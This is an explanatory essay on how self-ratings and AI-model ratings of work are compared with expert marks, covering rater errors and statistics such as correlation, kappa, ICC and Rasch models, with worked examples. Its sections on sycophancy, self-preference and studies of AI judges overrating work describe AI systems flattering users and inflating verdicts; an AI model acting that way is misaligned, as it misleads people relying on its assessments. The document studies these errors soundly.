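# Self-criticism and AI judgement as measures of performance

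## Self-ratings, AI ratings and expert ratings

Suppose a student finishes a history essay, thinks it is poor, and would give it 11 out of 20. She asks a chatbot how good it is, and its friendly reply describes the essay as strong and suggests a mark of 17. The examiner has not read the essay yet.

The student's 11 is a self-rating, a score or verdict that a person gives their own work. The chatbot's 17 is an AI rating, a score or verdict that an AI model gives a piece of work. The examiner's mark will be the expert reference, an expert's score or the average of several, used to check the other two. The question is which of those two is usually closer to the expert reference. The student would like to know tonight because she has to decide whether to rewrite the essay, and the only two scores she has are six marks apart.

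Suppose the examiner eventually gives the essay 14. The student's mark is then three too low and the chatbot's three too high, but one essay cannot show whether the student is habitually hard on herself or the chatbot habitually generous. Finding out takes many essays, and terms for the different ways a rater can be wrong. Most of these terms come from psychologists and examiners, who have worried about human raters for about a century. Researchers who study AI raters have borrowed them.

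### Why experts are the yardstick

The *Review of quality of marking in exams* (2013), an interim report on A-levels, GCSEs and other academic qualifications in England, describes a mark as a human judgement that only approximates the candidate's "true" score. Markers can score multiple-choice answers precisely, but equally skilled examiners will differ on long answers. Ofqual's *11 things we know about marking and 2 things we don't …yet* (2019), a post from England's exams regulator, gives the example of an essay on the effects of an earthquake that is on the border between "clear knowledge" and "detailed knowledge". Some examiners give it 7 and others give it 8, and it would be hard to argue that either mark is an error.

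Exam boards deal with this partly by rank. They call the senior examiners' mark "definitive", although according to *Marking consistency metrics*, some answers may have more than one legitimate mark and the system does not capture the others. When an assistant examiner's mark differs from the principal examiner's, the default assumption is that the assistant is wrong, according to *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers*. This is a convention for running an exam and does not prove that the senior examiner saw something the assistant missed.

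There are still decent reasons to use expert marks. The examiner's mark is the one with consequences for the student. Examiners also train on a shared mark scheme, which narrows the range of marks they can defend. Ofqual is explicit that this range has limits, and a mark of 3 for the earthquake essay would presumably be simply wrong. Averaging several examiners' marks removes some of their individual quirks but not a prejudice they all share, and Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, warns that raters can agree closely and still be inaccurate. The benchmark ratings Eckes describes are a more careful reference. A group of experts usually sets them by consensus for a range of typical performances.

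Disagreement among examiners limits how precise any verdict about the student or the chatbot can be. If competent examiners often differ by one mark on a given scale, a self-rating one mark from the reference is not a meaningful error.

### Order and level

Suppose the student rates ten of her own essays, each three marks below the examiner's score. She ranks them correctly but underestimates how good they are. A classmate might get his average score right but rate his worst essay above his best.

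Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, distinguish relative accuracy, which is getting the order right, from absolute accuracy, which is getting the level right. A doctor who correctly thinks she knows more about diabetes than about thyroid problems has the order right. Someone who predicts a B average and earns one has the level right. The usual summary of level is the mean error, the average of rating minus reference, which is negative for a rater who is too harsh. Rank agreement is how closely a rater's ordering of pieces of work matches the experts', whatever the level of the scores.

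Whether it matters more to get the level or the order right depends on the decision, and people in medicine disagree about it. Some researchers worry mainly about level, because a doctor who misdiagnoses a patient often never finds out, since the patient recovers anyway or goes elsewhere. Kevin Eva and Glenn Regehr have argued that practising doctors rarely need to grade themselves overall but do need to notice the particular case where they should slow down, which is closer to getting the order right. Fraundorf and colleagues think both are probably valuable and want studies that compare them directly. The student with her essay needs only the order to choose between two drafts, but she needs the level to decide whether either is good enough to hand in.

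The distinction is easy to miss because many studies report only a correlation between two sets of scores. Adding five marks to every AI rating would not change the correlation with the examiners' marks. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) starts an audit of AI essay markers from the observation that two raters can correlate equally well with human scores and still disagree about who passes.

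Calibration is the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. A doctor who expects 10% of her first diagnoses to be wrong, and is wrong in 10% of them, is well calibrated. Some psychologists use the word more loosely for any accuracy about level, so it is worth checking what a given paper means by it.

### How raters go wrong

Severity is a rater's steady tendency to score below the reference, and leniency is a steady tendency to score above it. One score isn't enough to show either tendency. The student's 11 against the examiner's 14 could be severity, or she could have misjudged that one essay. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, reviewed how psychologists had measured leniency and found several incompatible methods. The most popular compared a rater's average with the midpoint of the scale. That assumes average work sits at the midpoint,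 but, as they point out, employers try to raise it above that by selecting and training good staff. Comparing a rater's scores with expert scores avoids this problem. Anyone who knows the size of a steady error can subtract it. Correcting a rater's scores with a sample of work that experts have already scored is called anchoring.

Range compression means scoring everything near the middle, which overrates weak work and underrates strong work. A rater who gives every essay 12 out of 20 scores an essay worth 7 too high and one worth 17 too low. This makes a single harsh rating hard to interpret. When a strong student marks herself down, she may be severe, or she may be avoiding the top of the scale. In the second case, she would mark her weak essays up. Scores can also bunch away from the middle, so Saal and colleagues use "central tendency" for bunching around the midpoint and "restriction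 of range" for bunching anywhere. A chatbot that gives every essay between 16 and 18 is probably lenient, and it barely separates good essays from bad ones.

Halo occurs when an overall impression influences the scores on separate criteria. For example, a marker may give an essay a high score for evidence because it reads smoothly, even if the evidence doesn't deserve that score. In the weaker form, the impression affects the score only when the information needed to judge a criterion is ambiguous or missing. In the stronger form, it affects the score even when the essay contains everything needed to judge that criterion separately. High scores on every criterion do not alone prove halo, since people who write clearly may also argue well. Sunkavalli therefore counts as halo only the correlation among sub-scores that real differences in ability do not explain.

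Sycophancy is shifting a verdict beyond what the evidence warrants to please the person addressed. Unlike leniency, which inflates a stranger's mark as much as yours, sycophancy depends on the audience. A sycophantic rater changes the mark on an essay once you mention that you wrote it and hope it is good. The natural comparison is therefore with a blind rating, which an AI gives without knowing who the author is or what the author thinks of the work.

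The phrase "beyond what the evidence warrants" matters in that definition because a user may give a model a good reason to change its answer. *BASIL* (2025), a paper on measuring sycophancy, objects for this reason to the common method of counting how often a model changes its answer after the user speaks up. If the student explains that the assignment banned secondary sources, a chatbot that had marked her down for citing none ought to raise the mark. Researchers also increasingly distinguish "substantive" sycophancy, where the judgement moves with the user's views, from "social" sycophancy, which covers praise and validation. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) points out that the social kind need not involve any change in the underlying judgement. For example, a chatbot can praise the student's work at length and still give it 11 out of 20.

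It is unclear which way sycophancy would push the rating in the student's case. *BASIL* lists flattery and conformity of opinion as two forms of ingratiation, so a sycophantic AI might flatter her by saying that the essay is strong or conform by agreeing with her that it is poor.

### What a self-rating is about

"This essay is poor" and "I am bad at history" are different claims, but people easily go from one to the other. *Exploring the divergence between self-assessment and self-monitoring* (Eva and Regehr, 2010) reserves "self-assessment" for overall judgements of one's ability and uses "self-monitoring" for moment-by-moment judgements of how one is doing in a particular situation. *Self-Monitoring Accuracy over Time for a Complex Diagnostic Skill* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two questions for a medical student learning ultrasound: "How skilled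 am I as a sonographer?" and "How confident am I in my current task's execution?"

The two claims also need different evidence. The examiner's mark is direct evidence about the essay but only weak evidence that the student is bad at history, because she might have scored differently on another day or with other topics. Ofqual lists both among the reasons exam results vary. *A Critical Review of Research on Student Self-Assessment* (Andrade, 2019) excludes statements like "I am good at math" from its classification because they give a learner nothing to act on. A learner who says "I did not solve most of the algebra problems" at least knows where to start. The case for excluding global statements is stronger still when self-ratings are compared with an AI rating, since the chatbot has seen one essay and not the student's whole record.

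Self-criticism is any negative self-rating or negative remark about one's own work, whether or not experts would agree with it. It can be accurate, or even too generous. If the examiner gives the history essay 8, the student's negative self-rating of 11 was too high.

Self-critical remarks are harder to check than ratings, because people use them for more than reporting a judgement. Speer (2019), in *Reconsidering self‐deprecation as a communication practice*, argues against reading every such remark as a sign of low self-esteem. Saying "I'm going to sound really silly", for example, can head off criticism. The linguist Anita Pomerantz observed that in friendly conversation the expected reply to a self-deprecation is disagreement. A friend who agrees has in effect joined in the criticism. A therapist, however, may treat the same remark as something to explore. An interviewer for an English-language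 course may stay silent when an applicant criticises her own English, because contradicting her would imply that she does not need the course.

A student who tells a friend that her work is "rubbish" might be giving a considered verdict, being modest or asking for comfort, and her remark can't be compared numerically with an examiner's mark. A self-rating on the examiner's scale can be, though a student can be modest in numbers too. The problem gets worse when she types the remark to a chatbot. "This is probably terrible, but could you look at it?" may be mere politeness, but it becomes part of the text from which the model produces its rating.

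### The two meanings of AI self-assessment

The phrase "AI self-assessment" has two largely unrelated meanings. It can mean that a person assesses her own work with the help of an AI model, as the student did. The result is then an AI rating of human work. It can also mean that an AI model assesses its own output, for example when a chatbot writes an essay and then marks it.

The same procedure can produce both self-ratings and AI ratings. *UQLM* (2025) describes a Python package for estimating how reliable a model's answers are. The package gives one or more models a question and an answer, with instructions to score whether the answer is correct. In the sample code, one model answers and two different models judge. If the answering model is also used as a judge, its score is a rating of its own work.

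Sycophancy can inflate a model's rating of the user's work, while self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output higher than experts do, can inflate its rating of work it wrote itself. If a student lets a chatbot rewrite half of her essay and then asks it for a mark, both errors could raise the score, and she could not use the score alone to tell them apart.

### How a language model produces a rating

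A language model is a program that takes in text, calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks a token, and repeats. To get a rating, someone writes a prompt containing the piece of work, usually a rubric of criteria, and a request for a score. The model generates a judgement, and the user or a small program extracts the score. The 2025 paper *Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems* used a typical prompt, with instructions to give a score from 0 to 100 in double brackets, followed by detailed reasons. The paper averaged the scores from three runs of the prompt for each answer, since the same prompt can yield a different number each time.

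The same model can yield different scores for the same essay because it assigns probabilities to several possible scores. For example, if a model gives 7 a probability of 60%, 8 a probability of 30% and 6 a probability of 10%, the most likely score is 7, but the probability-weighted average is 7.2. *TrustJudge* (2025) favours the weighted average because the most likely score ignores the other probabilities. A second essay with 40% on 7, 30% on 5 and 30% on 4 would also get a 7, although its weighted average is only 5.5. Prompts can also include sample answers of low, middling and high quality to show the model how to use the scale. *Taming Variability* (2025) does this to reduce range compression. The student asked only once, about her own essay, and her chat included no rubric or sample essays.

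## How a rating is compared with expert ratings

Suppose three raters score the same six essays out of 100. One is the student who wrote them, and she is hard on herself. The other two are AI models, one of which scores everything near the middle while the other flatters. These are invented numbers:

| Essay | Experts | Harsh author | Compressing AI | Flattering AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 70 |
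| 2 | 55 | 45 | 61 | 65 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 62 | 75 |
| 4 | 65 | 55 | 63 | 70 |
| 5 | 70 | 60 | 64 | 80 |
| 6 | 75 | 65 | 65 | 75 |

Which of the three raters is most accurate depends on the statistic used. The author ranks the essays in the same order as the experts but gives each one ten marks too few. The compressing AI also ranks them in that order, and its average mark matches the experts', but its highest and lowest marks are only five apart. The flattering AI gets some of the order wrong and gives ten marks too many on average.

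### Correlation

Most studies report Pearson's correlation, r. If x is a rater's score for an essay, y is the experts' score, and x̄ and ȳ are the two averages, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where Σ means adding up over all the essays. It is 1 when the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line and about 0 when there is no straight-line relation. The formula subtracts each rater's own average and divides by each rater's own spread, so level and spread drop out. The author and the compressing AI both get a perfect 1. The flattering AI gets .66.

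Rank correlation (usually Spearman's) applies the same formula to the ranks, so it is 1 whenever the order matches the experts', even if the relationship isn't a straight line. The flattering AI's rank correlation is .68. Of the 15 possible pairs of essays, it orders ten as the experts do, reverses three and gives tied ratings in two.

### Errors in marks

Mean error and mean absolute error (MAE) are both in marks:

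Mean error = Σ(x − y) / n

MAE = Σ|x − y| / n

The author's mean error is −10 and her MAE is 10. The flattering AI has a mean error of +10 and an MAE of 10. The compressing AI has a mean error of 0 and an MAE of 6. Its mean error is 0 because it overrates the weak essays by as much as it underrates the strong ones. It helps to have both measures, because a rater with a mean error of zero can still be ten marks out on a particular essay, and MAE doesn't show which way the errors go. When MAE equals the size of the mean error, no errors have cancelled out, so they all go the same way.

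Subtracting each rater's mean error from that rater's scores changes the MAEs to 0 for the author, 6 for the compressing AI and 5 for the flattering AI. The compressing AI, which had the lowest MAE, now has the highest. In practice, this subtraction requires anchoring.

An error of one mark matters more on a two-mark question than on a ten-mark one, so *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) also divides each absolute error by the maximum mark for its criterion.

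Someone with a single essay wants to know how far out one score could be. Bland–Altman limits of agreement give a range for that:

Limits = mean error ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the errors)

If the errors follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall inside the limits. The author's limits are both −10 because her error never varies. The compressing AI's are −14.7 and +14.7, and the flattering AI's are −3.9 and +23.9, although six essays are far too few for a serious estimate. The method also includes a plot of each error against the average of the two scores. For the compressing AI, the points would slope from +10 for the weakest essay down to −10 for the strongest. This slope is typical of range compression, and the limits alone would not reveal it.

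### Kappa

Many decisions need only a category, such as pass or fail. The obvious measure is the share of essays that two raters put in the same category, but a rater who passes everyone will agree with the experts every time they pass someone. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement two raters would reach if each handed out their usual mix of categories at random.

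With a pass mark of 60, the experts pass four of the six essays, the author passes two, and both AIs pass all six. Each of the three raters agrees with the experts on four essays, or 67%. Chance agreement is 44% for the author, which gives a kappa of .40. For the AIs it is 67%, the same as their actual agreement, so their kappa is 0. If the pass mark is raised to 65, the compressing AI and the author both have a kappa of .33, even though no scores have changed.

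Kappa and other chance-corrected measures of agreement can be low and unstable when one category is rare, even if raters usually agree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares AI and human labels on texts from a range of earlier studies. In four of those studies, where under 14% of labels were positive, human coders agreed with each other more than 85% of the time, yet Krippendorff's alpha, one such measure, was below .45. With only 100 texts per study, changing one label could greatly change alpha.

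Plain kappa also treats a near miss and a wild miss alike. Quadratic weighted kappa, the standard measure in automated essay scoring, weights each disagreement by the square of its size:

κw = 1 − ΣwO / ΣwE

O is the observed count for each pair of scores, E is the count expected by chance, and w is the squared distance between the two scores. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, showed that the tables of counts are unnecessary, because the raw scores are enough. Their shortcut is equivalent to

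κw = 1 − Σ(x − y)² / [Σ(x − x̄)² + Σ(y − ȳ)² + n(x̄ − ȳ)²]

The author's figure is 1 − 600/1475, or .59. The compressing AI's is .38 and the flattering AI's is .28. Errors of level, spread and order all lower the figure, so a low value does not show which kind of error a rater made. The author's figure is below 1 only because of an error of level, and the compressing AI's only because of an error of spread.

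Vaughn and Justice also found that a linear scoring program that minimises squared error compresses the range, producing scores that are more bunched than the experts'. To maximise weighted kappa instead, a developer stretches those scores until they are as spread out as the experts', which keeps their order but increases the squared error. So two developers with the same data could build a program that compresses the range or one that doesn't, depending on which statistic they optimised.

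*Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), a paper on scoring argumentative essays, uses weighted kappa as its main measure but notes that the value depends on how the scores are distributed and how the scale is defined, and that the squared penalty may not match how serious a mistake is under the rubric. The paper still follows the usual convention of calling .60 to .80 "substantial" agreement, but these problems make it safer to treat such labels as loose.

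### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the pieces of work:

ICC = σ²(work) / [σ²(work) + σ²(rater) + σ²(residual)]

Here σ² is a variance, σ²(rater) is the variance from differences in raters' severity, and σ²(residual) is the remaining variance. This is the "absolute agreement" version for a single rater, often written ICC(2,1) or ICC(A,1). A "consistency" version leaves out σ²(rater), so differences in severity don't lower it. Versions for the average of several raters give higher values.

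The choice of version can change which of two raters scores higher. On absolute agreement with the experts, the author scores .64, the compressing AI .43 and the flattering AI .31. On consistency, she scores 1, and the flattering AI scores higher than the compressing one, at .57 against .38.

| Measure | Harsh author | Compressing AI | Flattering AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 | .66 |
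| Rank correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 | .68 |
| Mean error | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| MAE | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| MAE after subtracting mean error | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Limits of agreement | −10 to −10 | −14.7 to +14.7 | −3.9 to +23.9 |
| Cohen's kappa, pass mark 60 | .40 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | .59 | .38 | .28 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | .64 | .43 | .31 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 | .38 | .57 |

A student who wants a mark tonight, and has no expert-scored essays for correcting her own or an AI's ratings, should expect the smallest error from the compressing AI. If she only wants to know which essay is best, her own ratings are just as good. If her teacher has marked a few of her earlier essays, she can work out that she is ten marks too harsh and correct for it, which makes her rating more accurate than either AI's.

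### Separating severity from quality

The six-essay example is easy to analyse because every rater scored every essay, which is unusual. If one examiner's students average 55 and another's average 62, the first examiner may be harsher or may have weaker students. Psychometricians use many-facet Rasch models to separate examiners' harshness from students' ability.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted such models to scores from 1 to 5 for news summaries. Their equation is

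log [P(score is c + 1) / P(score is c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

where θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the rater's severity, δ is how hard it is to score well on the dimension in question (fluency, say), and τ is the height of the particular step from c to c + 1. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of getting the higher of two neighbouring scores.

If the right side is 0 for a rater of average severity deciding between a 3 and a 4, the two scores are equally likely. For a rater who is one unit more severe, the right side is −1, which makes the odds of a 4 about 1 to 2.7, or 27% if those are the only two options. Software estimates the qualities and severities by finding the values that make the observed scores most probable. This works only if the raters are linked, either by scoring some of the same work or through a chain of other raters who do. If two examiners are not linked, their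 scores can't be used to tell whether one is harsher or has weaker students.

The model's estimates of severity allow learners or raters to be compared on a common scale. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) uses such estimates to give each language learner a "fair average", the score expected from raters of average severity. *Rating the Raters* (2026) takes a scale built from human ratings of hate speech, holds fixed the values derived from those ratings for the texts and questions, and estimates how severe various AI models are on that scale. Every AI model was less severe than the median human rater.

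The equation gives each rater one severity for all work, so it describes the compressing AI poorly. The AI's estimated severity would be near average, and the problem would appear only in the residuals, the gaps between the AI's scores and those the model predicted.

Cong and colleagues studied those gaps by fitting one statistical model to ratings from eight humans and another to ratings from 17 fairly small open-weight AI models. The two groups' estimates of quality for 1,600 summaries correlated at .37, but the sizes of their residuals, compared dimension by dimension, correlated at only .15. Keeping only the three expert humans and the seven largest AI models raised the rank correlation for quality to .69, but the rank correlation for residual sizes was still only .09. AI raters can therefore agree fairly well with experts about which work is good and still be erratic on different cases.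 The AI models had particular trouble rating consistency, while the humans had particular trouble rating coherence.

### Dividing up the variance

Generalizability theory asks how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, and what would reduce the unwanted part. As *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains, classical test theory lumps all error together, whereas this approach splits it among raters, tasks, occasions and so on. For essays and raters, a score is

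score = overall average + essay effect + rater effect + (essay × rater) effect + noise

The essay × rater effect covers a particular rater's reaction to a particular essay, beyond general severity.

Suppose the essay variance is 60, the rater variance is 15, and the last two terms total 25. If the level of the scores matters, a single rater's score has a reliability of 60/100, or .60. If only their order matters, the rater variance, which reflects severity, is left out, and reliability is 60/85, or .71. Averaging four raters divides the 15 and the 25 by four, which raises the two reliabilities to .86 and .91. An exam board can run this calculation before deciding how many examiners to pay for. Sunkavalli applies both this method and a Rasch model to AI essay markers.

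Some errors do not shrink as a rater scores more work. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks on which AI judges score other AI systems. If a judge systematically overrates one system, adding test questions does not reduce the error, and only adding other judges helps. The same should apply when AI judges rate people's work. If a chatbot overrates a student's style, it will probably overrate her next ten essays too. The paper also has each judge score everything three times, because a single run cannot separate a judge's stable reaction to an answer from random variation.

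### How reliable the experts are

The six-essay example leaves out disagreement among the experts, which can be large. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for German legal reasoning, cites a study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' law exams on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest grades for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average. Only 42% of grades were within one point of the answer's mean grade.

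In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 92 medical students in Beijing interviewed a simulated patient. Each interview received a score out of 100 from one of ten faculty members and another from an AI model, DeepSeek-V3. After allowing for the AI score and the clinical case, differences between faculty raters accounted for 37% of the remaining variance in faculty scores, and 52% for communication skills alone. Some of what looks like AI error here therefore reflects which faculty member scored the student. No two faculty members scored the same interview, so how well they would have agreed with each other is unknown.

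The other results show why several measures are necessary. The AI's mean error was −1.26 marks, which was not statistically significant, and its MAE was 3.11. That MAE is low for a 100-point scale, but nearly everyone did well, and the faculty scores had a standard deviation of only 3.4. Giving every student the faculty median of 94 would have produced an MAE of at most 3.4. The rank correlation was .50 and the ICC .51, and the limits of agreement (faculty minus AI) ran from −4.95 to 7.48. Gao and colleagues estimate that the ICC would have been about .72 in a group with a more normal spread of ability, so the low ICC partly reflects how similar these students were. They recommend the AI scores for practice and feedback, and advise against unsupervised use in high-stakes decisions.

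Experts disagreed even more in a study of counselling. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) asked 15 counselling experts to rate 18 simulated sessions in Japanese, in which one AI model played the counsellor and another the client. The ICC for a single expert was .20 to .26 on four of the five scales. It was .03 on the fifth, which concerned how the counsellor handles a client's arguments against changing. The simulated clients put up little resistance, so the experts had little to judge on that scale.

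Low reliability in the experts' scores limits how accurate any rater can appear. Even a rater who knew the true quality of every session could expect a correlation with those scores no higher than the square root of their reliability. This ceiling is .50 for a single expert with a reliability of .25. The real ceiling may be a little higher, because an ICC for absolute agreement is also lowered when some experts score more harshly than others, which doesn't affect a correlation. Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling gives an estimate of what it would be with perfectly reliable experts. Psychologists call this correcting for attenuation.

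Averaging experts raises the ceiling. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters from the reliability R of one:

Reliability of average = kR / [1 + (k − 1)R]

If R is .25, the averaged ratings of nine experts have a reliability of .75, and the ceiling rises to .87. Kiuchi and colleagues report reliabilities of .79 to .84 for averaged ratings on the four better scales, which fit a panel of 15. But each session had eight to ten raters, and the formula gives roughly .69 to .76 for the median of nine. Kiuchi and colleagues do warn that their figures are not direct estimates for the averages they used.

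Compared with those averages, all four AI systems tested rated overall quality too high, by 1.17 to 1.93 points on a five-point scale. Unreliable expert ratings can't easily explain errors this large and consistent, because random disagreement mostly cancels out in a mean. Across all five scales, GPT-5.5 had a mean error of +1.04 and an MAE of 1.04, so almost all its errors were overestimates. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest to the panel, with an MAE of 0.60. Consistency between repeated runs did not indicate accuracy. ICCs between runs were as high as .96, and some systems with high ICCs gave ratings well above the panel's.

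### Comparing an AI with one expert

An AI can agree with experts better than they agree with each other, as is commonly claimed, and still be no better than a typical expert. When R is .25, as before, two experts correlate at .25, but one expert correlates with the average of nine others at √(.25 × .75), or .43, because the average contains less noise. An AI that correlates with that average at .43 has therefore only matched one expert, although .43 looks much better than .25.

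The fair comparison is a leave-one-rater-out test, which removes each human from the panel in turn and compares that person's ratings with the average of the others'. Hasan, Epstein and colleagues (2026) used this test in *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* for conversations between clinicians and simulated patients. Four professional raters watched recordings, and the researchers pooled ratings from the people who played the patients as a fifth source. The AI, GPT-5.4, read only transcripts.

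The AI's correlation with the average of all five human sources was .76. The humans' correlations with the average of the other four ranged from .63 to .83. The AI ranked third of six on correlation, second on ICC and first on MAE. It had a small advantage because its reference averaged five sources and each human's averaged four. The study makes one like-for-like comparison, against the four professional raters, in which the AI's correlation was .72 and the patient actors' was .68. The AI's result is respectable, but the researchers had picked this AI from ten candidate configurations using the same ratings, which probably raised its results slightly.

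A bigger problem is that Hasan and colleagues rescaled each human rater's scores so that the rater's lowest became 0 and highest became 1. This removes individual biases, as intended, but it also removes the evidence about severity. It would make both the harsh author and the compressing AI from the six-essay example look like perfect raters. The study is therefore decent evidence that the AI orders conversations about as well as a human does, but weak evidence about whether its scores are at the right level.

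Other studies use the comparison as a pass-or-fail test. Nagl and colleagues had three reviewers grade each of 45 legal answers without knowing who or what had written it, then tested whether an AI could replace a single reviewer. Two of the AI judges, from different companies, passed this test for the answers written by humans. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) calls an AI human-like if its average kappa with human raters is within one standard deviation of the human average of .80, so an AI can fail by agreeing with the humans too much.

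These tests don't help if the experts share a mistaken idea of good work. Medical supervisors, for example, tend to stress knowledge, while students give more weight to other abilities. A student who rates herself on her manner with patients could be right even if every supervisor disagrees with her.

### One correlation for a whole group of self-raters

When an AI scores 120 students, the same rater has scored everyone, so its severity doesn't affect the correlation with the expert ratings. When the students rate themselves, each score comes from a different rater, and differences in how they use the scale lower the correlation. The students may therefore be better judges of their own work than the AI, even if their ratings correlate at .40 with the experts' and the AI's correlate at .60.

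*Measuring Self-assessment* (Ward, Gruppen and Regehr, 2002) reviewed 67 studies from higher education and found that 41 relied on a correlation of this kind. It illustrates the problem with four imaginary students, whom an expert rates 7, 5, 3 and 1 out of 7. All four give themselves 5, so their self-ratings don't show who is better. (The paper calls the correlation zero, though strictly it is undefined when one set of scores never varies.) But each student also rates the other three, and all of them rank the four correctly. The best student rates the others below 5, and the worst rates them above 5.

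The second example has 120 people, of whom 100 rate themselves with perfect accuracy. Ten good performers grossly underrate themselves, and ten poor ones grossly overrate themselves. The correlation for the whole group is .24. Someone who read only that figure would conclude that people are bad at judging themselves, even though five in six of this group do it perfectly.

Comparing average self-ratings with average expert ratings can hide large individual errors, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Splitting the group into strong and weak performers is not enough either. Studies that do so often find that weak performers overrate themselves and strong performers underrate themselves, but Ward and colleagues point out that randomly generated self-ratings would show the same pattern.

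Unreliable expert ratings make these problems worse. In the medical studies for which the review quotes a figure, agreement between experts ranged from .27 for performance over a whole surgical rotation to .94 for a short videotaped interview. In one study, correcting for this unreliability raised the average correlation between students' and experts' ratings from .43 to .58, although the expert reliability of .70 that the review quotes for that study would raise it only to .51.

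They prefer instead to collect several self-ratings from each person and calculate a separate correlation for each person. In one study, medical students estimated their scores at ten exam stations, and the researchers checked whether each student knew which stations had gone well. How harshly a student rates herself overall then doesn't affect the result, just as it doesn't for an AI. However, a student who correctly thinks all her work is average gives the same score every time and gets no credit for being right. The method also doesn't show whether a student who ranks her ten stations perfectly knows if she failed them all.

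## How accurately people rate their own work

The student who gave her history essay 11 out of 20 had no mark scheme. She judged it by her own idea of a good essay, her memory of writing this one and a vague impression of how her classmates write. She may also have wanted to avoid disappointment. Each of these can make a self-rating differ from the examiner's mark.

### What goes into a self-rating

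People need a standard before they can rate anything, and broad questions let them choose a flattering one. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) gives the example of athleticism, which people can define by the sports they are good at. A question about shooting free throws leaves less choice. Rating an essay falls somewhere in between. A student who thinks good essays are fluent may rate hers on fluency while the examiner looks for evidence.

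Writers also know things that a reader can't see, such as how long the work took and what they meant to say. Pinedo, Panadero and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Accuracy Gap in Self-assessment*, asked 112 psychology students in Madrid to explain the gap between their own mark for an essay and the instructor's. Some said they had based their mark on effort or previous experience. Ratings that people give before a task have a similar problem, because they can depend more on the effort people plan to make than on their past results.

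Thirteen of the students pointed out that the instructor had also read everyone else's essay. A student has usually read only a few, and the feedback she gets may be too kind. Zell and Krizan note that people tend to take praise as evidence of ability even when the person praising them just wants to be liked.

Motives also affect self-ratings. People want to know how good they are, but they also want to hear that they are good, which pushes ratings up. Some people deliberately rate themselves low. One of the Madrid students, who marked herself two points lower than the instructor did, said she didn't like to praise herself because "then you get bad surprises". She would rather the teacher's mark came in higher than her own.

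Self-ratings made after a task are barely more accurate than those made before it, even though doing the task gives people fresh evidence about their performance. Zell and Krizan offer one reason for this. People who already think they are bad at something find the same task harder than more confident people who do equally well, and the difficulty then seems to confirm their low opinion.

### How well self-ratings track performance

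Zell and Krizan collected 22 meta-analyses of studies that correlated people's ratings of their own ability with test scores, grades or other people's ratings. The average correlation was .29. The lowest was .09, for nonverbal skills such as telling from someone's expression whether they are lying, and the highest was .63, for language. None of the other 20 was above .39.

If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .29 means that the better performer of two people picked at random will have given the higher self-rating about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

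Reviews of particular fields give broadly similar figures. *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, a meta-analysis covering tasks from studying to driving, puts the correlation at .32. For job performance, *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (2009) reports a correlation of .22 between employees' ratings and their supervisors', based on 115 samples and 37,752 people. Correcting for unreliable ratings raises it to .34. The correlation is higher for language learners, at .466 in *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment*, which covers 67 studies and more than 68,500 participants. That is well below the .63 in Zell and Krizan's collection, but the older figure came from only about 2,500 people.

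Most of these studies asked people about an ability or about their work in general, but the history student rated one essay. The closest evidence for that is a review of 160 articles, with 29,352 participants, on how well students' scores for their own work match an expert's. Its average result is equivalent to a correlation of about .44. The studies varied a lot and many left out important details of their methods, so .44 is only a rough guide to the correlation in any one class.

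*Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence*, a 2006 review by Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, found 17 usable studies containing 20 comparisons between doctors' self-ratings and an outside measure. In 13 of the comparisons, the two had little, no or an inverse relationship. In one study, 50 Australian general practitioners rated how well they could explain terms from evidence-based medicine, then tried to explain them to an interviewer who hadn't seen the ratings. Their explanations rarely matched their ratings and never exceeded them. In another study, doctors who thought they were better than others at detecting hidden emotions were worse at it.

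I would not conclude that doctors know themselves less well than other people do.

Many of the studies were small, and a study of 50 people will miss a true correlation of .3 nearly half the time. So counting the comparisons that found a relationship makes self-ratings look worse than averaging the correlations would. The doctors' rating form closely matched the one used for the outside measure in only three of the studies.

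Other figures may understate people's insight too. Ten of the meta-analyses in Zell and Krizan's collection reported correlations both with and without a correction for measurement error, and the correction raised the average from .27 to .35. Ward and colleagues also pointed out that a single correlation for a whole group mixes people's insight with differences in how they use the scale.

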